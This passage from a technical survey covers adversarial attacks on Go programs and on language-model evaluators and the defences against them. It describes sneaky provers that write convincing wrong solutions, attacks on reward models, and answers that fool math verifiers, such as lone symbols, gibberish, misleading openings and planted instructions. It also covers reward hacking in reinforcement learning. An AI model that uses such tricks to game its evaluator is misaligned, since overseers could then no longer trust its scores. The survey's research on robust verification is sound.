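In tests of 50 games each, the attacker's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo searched with a million visits per move, and was still 72% at ten million. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times as much search as 4,096 visits and takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Search helps little because the ring can be lost long before its capture. In one game shown on *Iterated adversarial training*, a page about a later, defended version, the attacker had surrounded the ring by move 193 but didn't capture it until move 231. A search that stops before the capture relies on the value function's estimate of whether the ring is safe, and that estimate is wrong. Each extra move of look-ahead multiplies the number of possible continuations, so reaching the capture on every important branch takes an enormous search.

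### Three attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adversarial training in December 2022. He started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won 6% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 search visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the defended program, using about half as much compute as the original attack. The retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. According to *Early adversarial training*, the attack was still cyclic, but the ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

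In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much of this training. The original attacker never beat the defended program, but further training against it raised the attacker's win rate to 92%, using 8% of the compute used for the defence. An attacker that builds an unusually large ring won 56% of games against the strongest network of May 2024, even at 65,536 visits.

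Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the same team, calls it the gift attack because KataGo gives up two stones for no reason. KataGo then tries to recapture, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, prevents it, so the attacker can revive a group of stones that was effectively dead. The attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

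The second defence was to alternate between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new KataGo. By the end, KataGo could beat all the attackers it had trained against, including those from the earliest rounds. But it lost to new attackers, all of which still used rings.

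| Program under attack | Cyclic attacker | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trained further again | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, leaves its stones open to capture | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
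| KataGo after nine rounds | New, passes in its first moves | 91.5% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

The nine rounds made attacks harder at high search. The original attack soon worked at 4,096 visits, but the new attacker, which won 81% of games at 512 visits, stopped improving at 4,096 visits with a 4% win rate after about 1,400 GPU-days. At low search, the defence didn't slow the attacker down. After 500 GPU-days it was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had managed against undefended KataGo.

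Extensive search didn't make the defended program safe either. Tseng and colleagues continued training the attacker from the loop, and it won 42% of games when the program used 65,536 visits. The extra training took 26% of the compute used to train the defended program.

The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo and other leading Go programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small areas of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local test of whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. A cyclic attacker trained against it still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so convolution doesn't explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect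 the cause is either self-play training or deep learning in general.

KataGo itself switched to transformers in August 2026, and the new networks are its strongest yet. Its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they can't measure a weakness that none of those networks exploits. The vision transformer's losses give reason to doubt that the switch alone has fixed the problem.

Two other studies from 2026 found that strong play is poor evidence of robustness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that closely matched agents in the card game Legends of Code and Magic were 28 points apart when they faced an attacker trained to beat them. The result rests on only one attack per agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

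Both groups of Go researchers had proposed training an agent against a population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this remedy in a two-player environment. An agent trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all the agents trained with two-player methods, including population training. But new attackers eventually beat agents from every method more than half the time.

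### Verifiers that train against a deceptive writer

Language evaluators can go through the same loop. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried it on elementary-school math problems. A language model called the prover wrote solutions in one of two roles. It earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when its role was helpful, and for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier when its role was sneaky. An answer key showed which solutions were correct.

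Each round began by training a new verifier from the same starting point. Its training data mixed solutions from the original prover with those from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct. A new prover then trained against this verifier until its wrong solutions scored as high as its correct ones.

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained separate provers that had only the sneaky role, using three reward rules. These attackers needed more training steps to fool the verifier from round to round, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. A verifier built with about a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all the attacks for 8,000 steps in every round after the first. A verifier ten times smaller remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the last round. Later verifiers were also better at picking a correct solution from a large sample of solutions, half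 of them wrong.

The gains depended on the setup. The verifier didn't become more robust when it was as large as the prover. The researchers suspect that a prover of similar size can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes, though they couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause.

The reward rule also mattered. In the version that worked best, a solution that the verifier scored below average always earned a penalty, even if it fitted the prover's role. In another version, which put fitting the role first, the number of steps to an exploit didn't rise consistently. The researchers hypothesize that the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles. A verifier could then separate them by style without learning to find mistakes, and it would accept a wrong solution written in the helpful style.

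The wrong solutions that still fooled the verifier also became subtler. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single flaw, such as an equation that doesn't match the words of the problem. In a pilot study with a flawed design, people with limited time also caught fewer of the later ones. In subjects without an answer key, labelling solutions therefore gets harder as the training loop succeeds.

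Kirchner and colleagues describe their test attacks as "far from complete". The attacks were adaptive, since each trained against the finished verifier. But they all used the same kind of prover, and they were limited to 8,000 steps, so they can't show what a longer attack would find.

### Reward models without an answer key

For open-ended responses, the loop needs another source of labels. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ the score from the second one, and T the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. They trained a language model to write responses that maximize

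R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T
R₁ − C otherwise

The weight λ is usually above 1, and C is large enough that the second line always gives the lower reward. The attacker therefore looks for responses that one reward model rates above average and the other rates very low.

This attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one of them with 340 billion parameters. The models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. In a test with a gold model, the attack found a response for each of the 128 test prompts that the evaluator scored above average and the gold model scored far below average. Ordinary training to maximize the evaluator's score succeeded on only 1% of prompts, even when continued for three times as long as was useful. A developer who looked only for failures that arise in ordinary training would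 have thought the evaluator much safer than it was.

Bukharin and colleagues kept the attacks on which the two models disagreed most and assumed these responses were bad. This assumption is reasonable only for extreme disagreement. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative one among the attacker's responses (−0.70).

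They paired each attack with an ordinary, better-than-average response, labelled the ordinary one as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. After two rounds of retraining, their attack no longer worked.

An attacker's failure to beat an evaluator is only weak evidence that the evaluator is robust, as the Go experiments show. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did poorly against the latest KataGo, which could have been mistaken for a successful defence. But the final attacker beat all three of those versions, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had simply got stuck.

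Bukharin and colleagues provide better evidence by testing the retrained reward models with a different kind of optimization, reinforcement learning. Training could run for three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models before reward hacking appeared. The policy was trained to maximize the score directly, not to find disagreement, so the protection extended to a kind of search that the retraining loop had not used.

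The method can't find a mistake that both reward models make. If both overrate long answers, R₁ − λR₂ doesn't reward the attacker for writing them, so training doesn't correct the evaluator's error. The models in the gold-model experiment differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared many mistakes.

### When ordinary training makes a verifier easier to fool

Extra training on typical examples doesn't protect a verifier from inputs that fool it, even if the training makes it more accurate. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied verifiers that compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known correct answer. They trained a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters on examples of good judgments. The share of correct answers it recognized in a difficult test set rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers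 that were correct rose from 68% to 73%.

When they used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, its scores for the trained model's answers jumped after about 450 iterations, but GPT-4o's judgments of that model's answers later fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The less accurate verifier they had started from did not cause this collapse.

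The researchers then wrote 13 kinds of fooling answer and tried them on many verifiers, using 471 problems. These are the shares of wrong answers accepted for four of the 13 kinds:

| Verifier | Misleading opening | Empty symbols such as "{" | Gibberish | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before extra training | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 5.3% |
| The same model, after extra training | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 16.1% |
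| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 4.5% | 18.9% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

A misleading opening is a sentence that, for example, claims the answer is known to be correct. The extra training made the small verifier worse on three of these four kinds of answer. Before that training, it already accepted empty symbols almost a quarter of the time, yet reinforcement learning hadn't exploited this. The researchers think their policy was too weak to find the flaw. This fits the earlier finding that a model must produce a pattern by itself before training can reinforce it. It also means that a training run without exploits doesn't prove the verifier is sound.

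Larger verifiers were harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics still accepted many fooling answers. The small xVerify models did best. They give a verdict directly, whereas most of the other verifiers write out their reasoning first. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that a fooling answer can steer this reasoning. When they trained a policy against the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, the policy's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgments throughout training.

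On open-ended tasks, by contrast, judges that reasoned held up better than those that didn't. Matching a short answer to a known one takes little reasoning, so reasoning may help less on that task, and the added exposure may outweigh the benefit. The xVerify models were also trained on different data, which could explain part of their advantage.

Developers can avoid these attacks by comparing answers with hand-written rules, but rules reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats. In these tests, rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues got their best results by applying the rules first and using a model to check only the answers the rules rejected. Training with this combination raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. Accuracy reached only 55.6% with the 1.5-billion-parameter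 verifier that had received extra training.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks for agents using simulated phone apps, has a similar design. It compares fixed details such as identifiers exactly and uses a language model to judge only flexible text, such as the wording of a message. Code-like strings in that text fooled the judge, and the developers fixed this by adding a style check.

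On 450 recorded attempts, the Gaia2 verifier agreed with human labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a judge that relied entirely on a language model. These figures measure accuracy, and testing robustness would require training a new agent against the repaired judge. The style check also doesn't stop attacks written in natural prose. But the exact comparisons limit such attacks, because no wording can make the judge accept a message sent to the wrong person.

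### Updating the evaluator during optimization

The evaluators discussed so far stayed fixed while an attacker or a policy trained against them. A developer can also correct the evaluator during the run, before a mistake spreads. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts that replacing the evaluator at regular intervals would help, though they didn't test this.

Developers have time to make such corrections during reinforcement learning. In the experiments with empty answers, the judge had rewarded between 234 and 804 of them before exploitation began. A developer who checked a random 1% of all rewarded answers would have about a 10% chance (0.99²³⁴) of missing all of 234 bad ones, and about a 0.03% chance of missing all of 804. Such an audit would probably have caught the problem in time if the developer could recognize a bad answer, which is easy when the answer is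 a lone "{" but hard when it is a proof with a subtle error.

Best-of-n gives no such warning, but the developer can still label the winning candidates and retrain the evaluator before the next batch of questions.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a way to study how fast a flaw spreads. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model against seven flawed verifiers, including a language-model judge and a verifier that applies outdated rules. An exact program also scores every answer, so the gap between the reward and the true score can be measured at every training step. But a developer who had such a program would normally use it as the reward.

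Updating the evaluator also creates a risk that it and the policy will drift into the same errors. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes a method in which a policy, a world model and a reward model improve one another over several rounds. If the world model wrongly predicts that a loose grip holds a cup, and the reward model learns from those predictions, the policy will learn loose grips and the other two models will rate them as successful. More rounds will only reinforce the error. Data from real attempts with known outcomes would stop the models from reinforcing it.

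These real attempts go out of date because training changes the policy behavior that the verifier has to judge. The survey notes that some statistical methods recalibrate continuously to handle this. Their guarantees hold only over the long run, so they don't limit the number of mistakes in any particular short period.

### Do the mistakes run out?

Whether repeated training makes an evaluator robust depends on how its mistakes are distributed. Suppose that 0.1% of a base policy's outputs fool the evaluator, and that each round of training removes the most common remaining kind of mistake. If each kind is half as common as the one before, nine rounds leave 1/512 of the original rate, or about two outputs in a million. A search could then draw about 500 times as many samples at the same risk of finding one that fools the evaluator. But if the 0.1% consists of 1,000 equally common kinds, nine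 rounds remove less than 1% of the mistakes, and the search can draw hardly any more samples.

Cyclic attacks in Go look more like the second case. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer lists some ways they can differ: the size of the ring, whether it encloses an empty space of its own, whether the group inside it is safe, and how many free points each group has. Ten such features with two options each would give 1,024 combinations. Self-play explores ordinary fights between groups fairly well but rarely produces rings, so the network has little experience of them. Each attacker finds one or two of the resulting flaws and has no incentive to find the rest.

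Human novices can learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation, and the variations make little difference to them. The number of kinds of mistake therefore depends partly on the learner. If KataGo had generalized from its first hundred examples, one round of training might have been enough. Tseng and colleagues say the two main things current methods lack are this kind of generalization and enough variety in the attacks used for training.

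The gift attack has a different cause. According to KataGo's developer, similar shapes often occur in real games but are harmless there because the superko rule almost never matters. Changing the rule doesn't change the network's predictions. The network has learned a pattern that is nearly always correct, and the exception appears only two or three moves ahead, so extra search corrects this error more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

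Some repairs remove a whole family of mistakes. The rule against early passing ended the passing attack, and when a check compares identifiers exactly, an agent cannot argue about whether they match. After the passing repair, the next successful attack took about 100 times as much compute, although part of the increase came from training against deeper search. Such repairs work where someone can state the correct behavior precisely, but nobody has written a simple rule for KataGo that identifies which rings are safe.

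Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took little compute, but finding the attacks took much more. Over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender, so most of a defender's compute goes into finding its own weaknesses. A real attacker needs only one weakness, and one was found using less than 5% of the compute that went into the defended program. Faster ways to generate varied attacks would help the defender most, since it has to find many.

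It is easier to protect an evaluator from the developer's own search, which draws from a known base policy and doesn't adapt to each repair. Only mistakes common enough to appear in the sample matter, and retraining on the highest-scoring false positives removes the ones this search finds. The protection weakens when the developer draws many more samples or replaces the base policy, because the search then reaches candidates that earlier rounds didn't produce.

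## Can the search be restrained so that the evaluator's mistakes matter less?

A developer who can't repair an evaluator can still limit how much the search relies on its scores. The search can draw fewer candidates, choose less greedily among them, or penalize candidates whose scores look unreliable. Each method needs something besides the scores, such as the true values of some candidates or a base policy that rarely does harm.

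### Drawing fewer samples

The simplest restraint is to draw fewer candidates per prompt, which means using a smaller n. To choose n, a developer can draw many candidates for a set of held-out prompts, measure their true values, and pick the n at which the evaluator's top-scoring candidates have the highest average true value. This works whatever kind of mistakes the evaluator makes, as long as the held-out prompts resemble the ones the system will receive later. The main drawback is the labelling needed to measure the true values.

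Raising n can improve the average response while also letting more bad ones past the evaluator. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 prompts from a collection of film reviews. As n grew from 1 to 32, the average true value improved, but the number of unacceptable responses that the evaluator rated as good rose from 104 to 210. If one bad response does more harm than several slightly better ones do good, the developer should use a smaller n than the one with the best average.

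The right n also differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, half of a model's answers are correct and 1% are adversarial inputs that outscore every correct answer. On hard prompts, 1% are correct and 0.001% are adversarial.

| Samples (n) | Correct on easy prompts | Correct on hard prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 93% | 6% | 49% |
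| 50 | 61% | 39% | 50% |
| 700 | 0.1% | 99% | 50% |

No single number of samples per prompt gets the average above 50%. Using 6 samples on easy prompts and 700 on hard ones would raise it to 96%, but the developer would have to know which prompts are hard.

Some methods adjust n to each prompt using only the scores. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, weigh the top score against a penalty for each sample drawn. If the distribution of scores is known, the best rule is to stop when another sample would raise the top score, on average, by less than the penalty for drawing it. Their algorithm learns this stopping point while it samples. On two sets of chat prompts, it did as well as best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer samples.

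This saves computation, but it doesn't protect against the evaluator's mistakes, because the rule treats every score as correct. It can even search longest when the scores are least trustworthy. Suppose the rule subtracts 0.01 from the final score for each sample drawn. If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, it draws 100 samples on average. If they have the heavy tail Pr(score > z) = 1/z³, it draws about 350, because the chance of a huge score justifies more sampling under the rule, even if that score would be an error.

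Huang and colleagues point out that in best-of-n, n sets both how many candidates the search compares and how far it can move from the base policy. Several other methods control the two separately.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposed one way to restrain the search, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem through the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. The system might cause a market crash because its objective doesn't penalize one.

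A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by score and returns a random one from the top fraction q. With q = 10%, for example, a program can draw 1,000 candidates and return any of the best 100 with equal probability. At q = 100%, the quantilizer is the same as the base policy, and as q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer.

The guarantee follows from a limit on probabilities. If the base policy produces output y with probability p(y), the quantilizer produces it with a probability P(y) of at most p(y)/q. Let h(y) be the harm that y does, which is never negative. Then

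expected harm = Σ P(y)·h(y) ≤ Σ p(y)·h(y)/q = (1/q) × the base policy's expected harm

The bound holds for any such measure of harm, including one that nobody has written down.

In the earlier example, 20% of answers are correct and 0.1% are adversarial inputs that outscore them. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks at random from the top-scoring 10% of answers, which consists of the 0.1% that are adversarial and 9.9% that are correct. It therefore returns an adversarial input 1% of the time, ten times the base rate, and a correct answer 99% of the time. Drawing more candidates doesn't change these figures, but it eventually reduces the accuracy of best-of-n almost to zero.

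The essay *when to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing gives the highest possible average score if no output may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before selection. Quantilizing gives the top-scoring outputs as much probability as the limit allows and every other output none. Best-of-n obeys a similar limit, since it makes no output more than n times as likely, but its average score is lower. With normally distributed scores, the best of 100 samples averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while the top 1% averages 2.67. However, the quantilizer has to draw many more than 100 candidates to identify the top 1% accurately.

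A developer can choose q by weighing the score against the worst possible error. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator overrates the base policy's outputs by at most 0.01 on average. In the worst case, all this overrating falls on the outputs that the quantilizer picks from, so the evaluator overrates those outputs by an average of 0.01/q.

| q | Average score | Largest average overrating | Guaranteed average true value |
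|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2.5% | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best at about q = 2.5%. If the mistakes are spread more evenly, a smaller q would do better, but the developer couldn't rely on it.

The bound is useful only if the base policy is safe enough. If the base policy causes serious harm 5% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 1% could cause serious harm every time. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted base distribution would come from.

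The protection also weakens when a system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q = 50% at each of 20 steps, each step becomes at most twice as likely, but a particular sequence can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. If the harm comes from the combination of steps, the limit on each step hardly helps. Quantilizing whole plans restores the limit of 1/q, but the system has to generate many complete plans before acting.

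### Softened selection

A quantilizer treats all candidates above its cutoff alike. Soft best-of-n instead prefers higher scores gradually. It draws n candidates and picks each with a probability proportional to

e^(λ · score)

At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

The protection this gives depends on the scale of the scores. With λ = 1, a candidate that scores 10 points above 99 tied candidates is still selected 99.6% of the time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* therefore analyzes scores converted to ranks between 0 and 1, so an extreme score counts only as a high rank. With ranks, λ = 10 and a large sample, no output becomes more than about ten times as likely as in the base policy.

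The HedgeTune algorithm tunes λ using a set of candidates with known scores and true values. It looks for the λ at which the scores and true values of the selected outputs have zero covariance. Stronger selection helps up to this point because higher-scoring outputs still tend to be better. Above this λ, they tend to be worse. The true values can come from a judge that is too slow for everyday use. HedgeTune can also choose n for best-of-n.

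HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true value changes direction at most once as best-of-n or a similar method selects harder. A developer who finds a peak would therefore know that it is the only one.

But the theorem covers any bounded true value, which is too broad. Suppose that in the running example, one output in a million is a correct answer that outscores even the adversarial inputs. Best-of-n is then right 97% of the time with 24 samples, 1% with 10,000, and more than 99.9% with 10 million, so the curve changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion does hold if average true value changes direction at most once as the score rises. That is plausible for many evaluators, but a developer can't assume it.

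In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and true value among the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with the best λ got an average true value about 10% higher than best-of-n did.

In another experiment, small evaluators with 44 million parameters learned from a larger reward model's preferences, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. The evaluators then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When best-of-n made the true value rise and then fall, a well-chosen λ kept it at its peak. When the evaluator's preferences were wrong throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the evaluator. A developer with only a few true values, or inaccurate ones, would choose λ less well.

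### Pessimism about rare outputs

Huang and colleagues' method assumes that the evaluator's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs, ε², is small. Let w(y) be the number of times as likely an output becomes after selection, and let A be the average of w² over the base policy's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error after selection ≤ √(A · ε²)

For best-of-n, A is about n/2, so the possible error grows with the sample. To keep A small, the method chooses the output distribution that maximizes

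average score − β · (A − 1)/2

The term (A − 1)/2 is the paper's form of the chi-squared divergence from the base policy, and β sets how heavily the method penalizes it. Because w is squared, greatly boosting a rare output incurs a large penalty, whatever the output's score.

In the best solution, w is (score − t)/β for outputs that score above a threshold t, and zero for the rest. The probabilities have to add up to 1, which determines t. The algorithm approximates this distribution in three steps:

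1. It draws N candidates and uses their scores to estimate t.
2. It goes through candidates in random order and accepts each one that scores above t with probability (score − t)/(R − t), where R is the highest possible score.
3. It returns the first candidate it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns a fresh sample from the base policy.

Suppose in the running example that ordinary wrong answers score 0.2, correct answers 0.8 and adversarial inputs 1. With β = 0.1, t is about 0.30. The algorithm accepts every adversarial input it draws and 71% of the correct answers. Because correct answers are 200 times as common as adversarial inputs, 99.3% of the answers it returns are correct. It draws an average of about seven candidates to accept one. A larger N only makes the estimate of t more accurate.

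The result depends on β. With β = 0.001, the method behaves more like a maximizer and returns an adversarial input 20% of the time. With β = 0.3, it restrains the search so much that 48% of its answers are ordinary errors.

For a large enough N, and leaving out a constant factor, Huang and colleagues proved that

regret ≤ √(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β

where C is the coverage, as in their bound for best-of-n. N doesn't appear, so drawing more candidates never weakens the guarantee. Accuracy can still fall as N grows if it starts out above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level. The best β depends on C and ε, which a developer may have to estimate.

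The researchers tested the method on GSM8K with answers from Phi-3-Mini. These are the changes in accuracy compared with a single answer, each with a margin of about one point:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

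Pessimism prevented the loss from the weakest evaluator but made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison gave pessimism an advantage, because the researchers chose the best β for each evaluator but kept n at 8,192. In a separate comparison using the weakest evaluator and several generators, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy kept rising.

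A fixed β applies the same caution to every prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts the caution for each prompt using the Hill estimator, which measures how far the highest scores spread out above a cutoff. The method selects more boldly when the spread is small (a light tail) and more cautiously when it is large (a heavy tail). In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, it did better than fixed strategies with a range of generators and reward models. But a few excellent answers can also produce a heavy tail, and the extra caution would then lose those answers.

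### Is best-of-n already optimal?

Huang and colleagues concluded that best-of-n is suboptimal in general, even with the best possible n. Block, who coauthored that paper, reached a more favorable conclusion with Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026). Their paper measures success by win rate, the probability that the selected output is better than a random output from the base policy, with ties counting as half.

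It also measures the evaluator's error differently. Let δ be the rate at which the evaluator picks the wrong one of two random outputs. Leaving out a constant factor, Sriraman and Block proved that the regret of best-of-n, now measured in win rate, is at most

n · δ · log(1/δ) + E(n / log(1/δ))

E(M) is the share of the ideal policy's probability that a search can't reproduce if it can make each output at most M times as likely as the base policy does. If 20% of the base policy's answers are correct and the ideal policy returns only those, each becomes five times as likely, so E(M) is zero for any M of 5 or more. There is also a proof that no other method based on sampling and scoring can guarantee a regret lower by more than a logarithmic factor, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal.

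The two results are compatible because win rate ignores how much better one output is than another. Suppose most outputs have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but one in 1,000 is worth 100. A cautious system always returns an output worth 0.99, while a bold one returns an output worth 100 10% of the time and one worth 0.5 otherwise. The cautious system has a win rate of about 99%, and the bold one only about 55%. But the bold system's average true value is 10.45, more than ten times as high. Huang and colleagues' hardest cases for best-of-n depend on rare outputs with unusually high value, which barely affect the win rate.

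The papers also make different assumptions about the evaluator. Multiplying every score by ten greatly changes the mean squared error, but it doesn't change δ or the candidate that best-of-n picks. When answers are either right or wrong, average true value and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find best-of-n nearly optimal with the right n.

Sriraman and Block argue that win rate suits chat and creative writing better, because people usually compare two responses and nobody observes a true numerical value. This is a good reason to use win rate to measure everyday quality, but it is a poor measure of safety. Giving disastrous advice once in 1,000 answers lowers a system's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, however bad the disaster is.

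Choosing n well remains essential, because the first term in the bound grows with n. Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N candidates and return a random one from the top N/M. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which they derived from a penalty on making outputs more than M times as likely. Its regret is at most about

M · δ + E(M) + 1/N

Only the last term contains N, and it shrinks as N grows. With M = 5 and δ = 0.1%, the sum approaches 0.5% in the example with 20% correct answers. They also proved that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than this one when measured by win rate, but they report no experiments. They expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice when developers don't need results to keep holding at large N, because this method also requires tuning M.

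### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

The chi-squared penalty depends on how much more likely an output becomes, not on what it contains. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a method, called caution, that lowers a response's score if its content appears unfamiliar.

To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers use the reward model's internal features, the numbers that one of its layers computes from a prompt and a response. They train a small second network to predict these features on ordinary responses from the base policy. It learns to predict them well for the kind of text it has seen and usually does worse on other text. The squared prediction error is the measure of unfamiliarity, and the search picks the response with the highest

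score − λ · (prediction error)²

Training this network requires prompts and sampled responses, but nobody has to label the responses as good or bad.

The researchers drew up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with the OASST reward model. They trained the second network only on GSM8K problems and then also tested it on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512:

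| Problems | Score alone | Score with penalty | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the two harder sets, picking the most familiar response without using the reward model's score worked better than combining the score with familiarity, so a developer would have gained more by dropping the score than by correcting it.

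Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The researchers think the penalty lowered its rank because the response lacked the final line that the prompt required. In another example, a short, correct answer in the requested format rose from 976th place to first. An evaluator can also overrate answers that have no such visible flaw.

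Accuracy at 512 samples was 81.0% when the second network learned to predict the reward model's features, but at most 74.9% when it learned to predict those of a randomly initialized network. Larger second networks predicted the features better but gave slightly lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well and so failed to flag them.

A response's familiarity doesn't determine whether it is correct. If many of the model's answers misread a problem in the same way, that misreading is familiar and incurs no penalty. A search that can change the text freely might also find a bad response with both a high score and a low prediction error. The experiments didn't test this because they used best-of-n, which only chooses among ordinary samples.

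### Using several reward models

Disagreement between reward models is another sign that a score may be wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores of several models: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average.

Suppose five models score two responses. The first response gets 10 from one model and 1 from each of the others, and the second gets 2.5 from all five. The first has the higher average, 2.8 to 2.5, so one model's mistake determines the choice if we pick by average. Picking by lowest score selects the second, 2.5 to 1. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from each average also selects the second, 2.5 to 1.5.

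Taking the lowest score from several models prevents overrating as long as at least one of them doesn't overrate the response. If five models each independently overrated a random 0.1% of outputs, all five would overrate only about one output in 10¹⁵. But the models usually start from similar language models and learn from similar data, so their errors overlap. If each overrates 0.1% of outputs and 0.01% are overrated by all five, the ensemble allows only about ten times as many samples as a single model at the same risk. Adding more models that share those errors doesn't help.

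Eisenstein and colleagues recognized this limit early, in a 2023 paper cited in *From Curiosity to Caution*, whose title includes the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" about ensembles. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement is also a poor guide among ordinary responses.

Running several reward models also takes more memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a way to estimate uncertainty from a single trained reward model. The estimate then has to indicate where that model is wrong without using other models' scores for comparison.

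### The price of restraint

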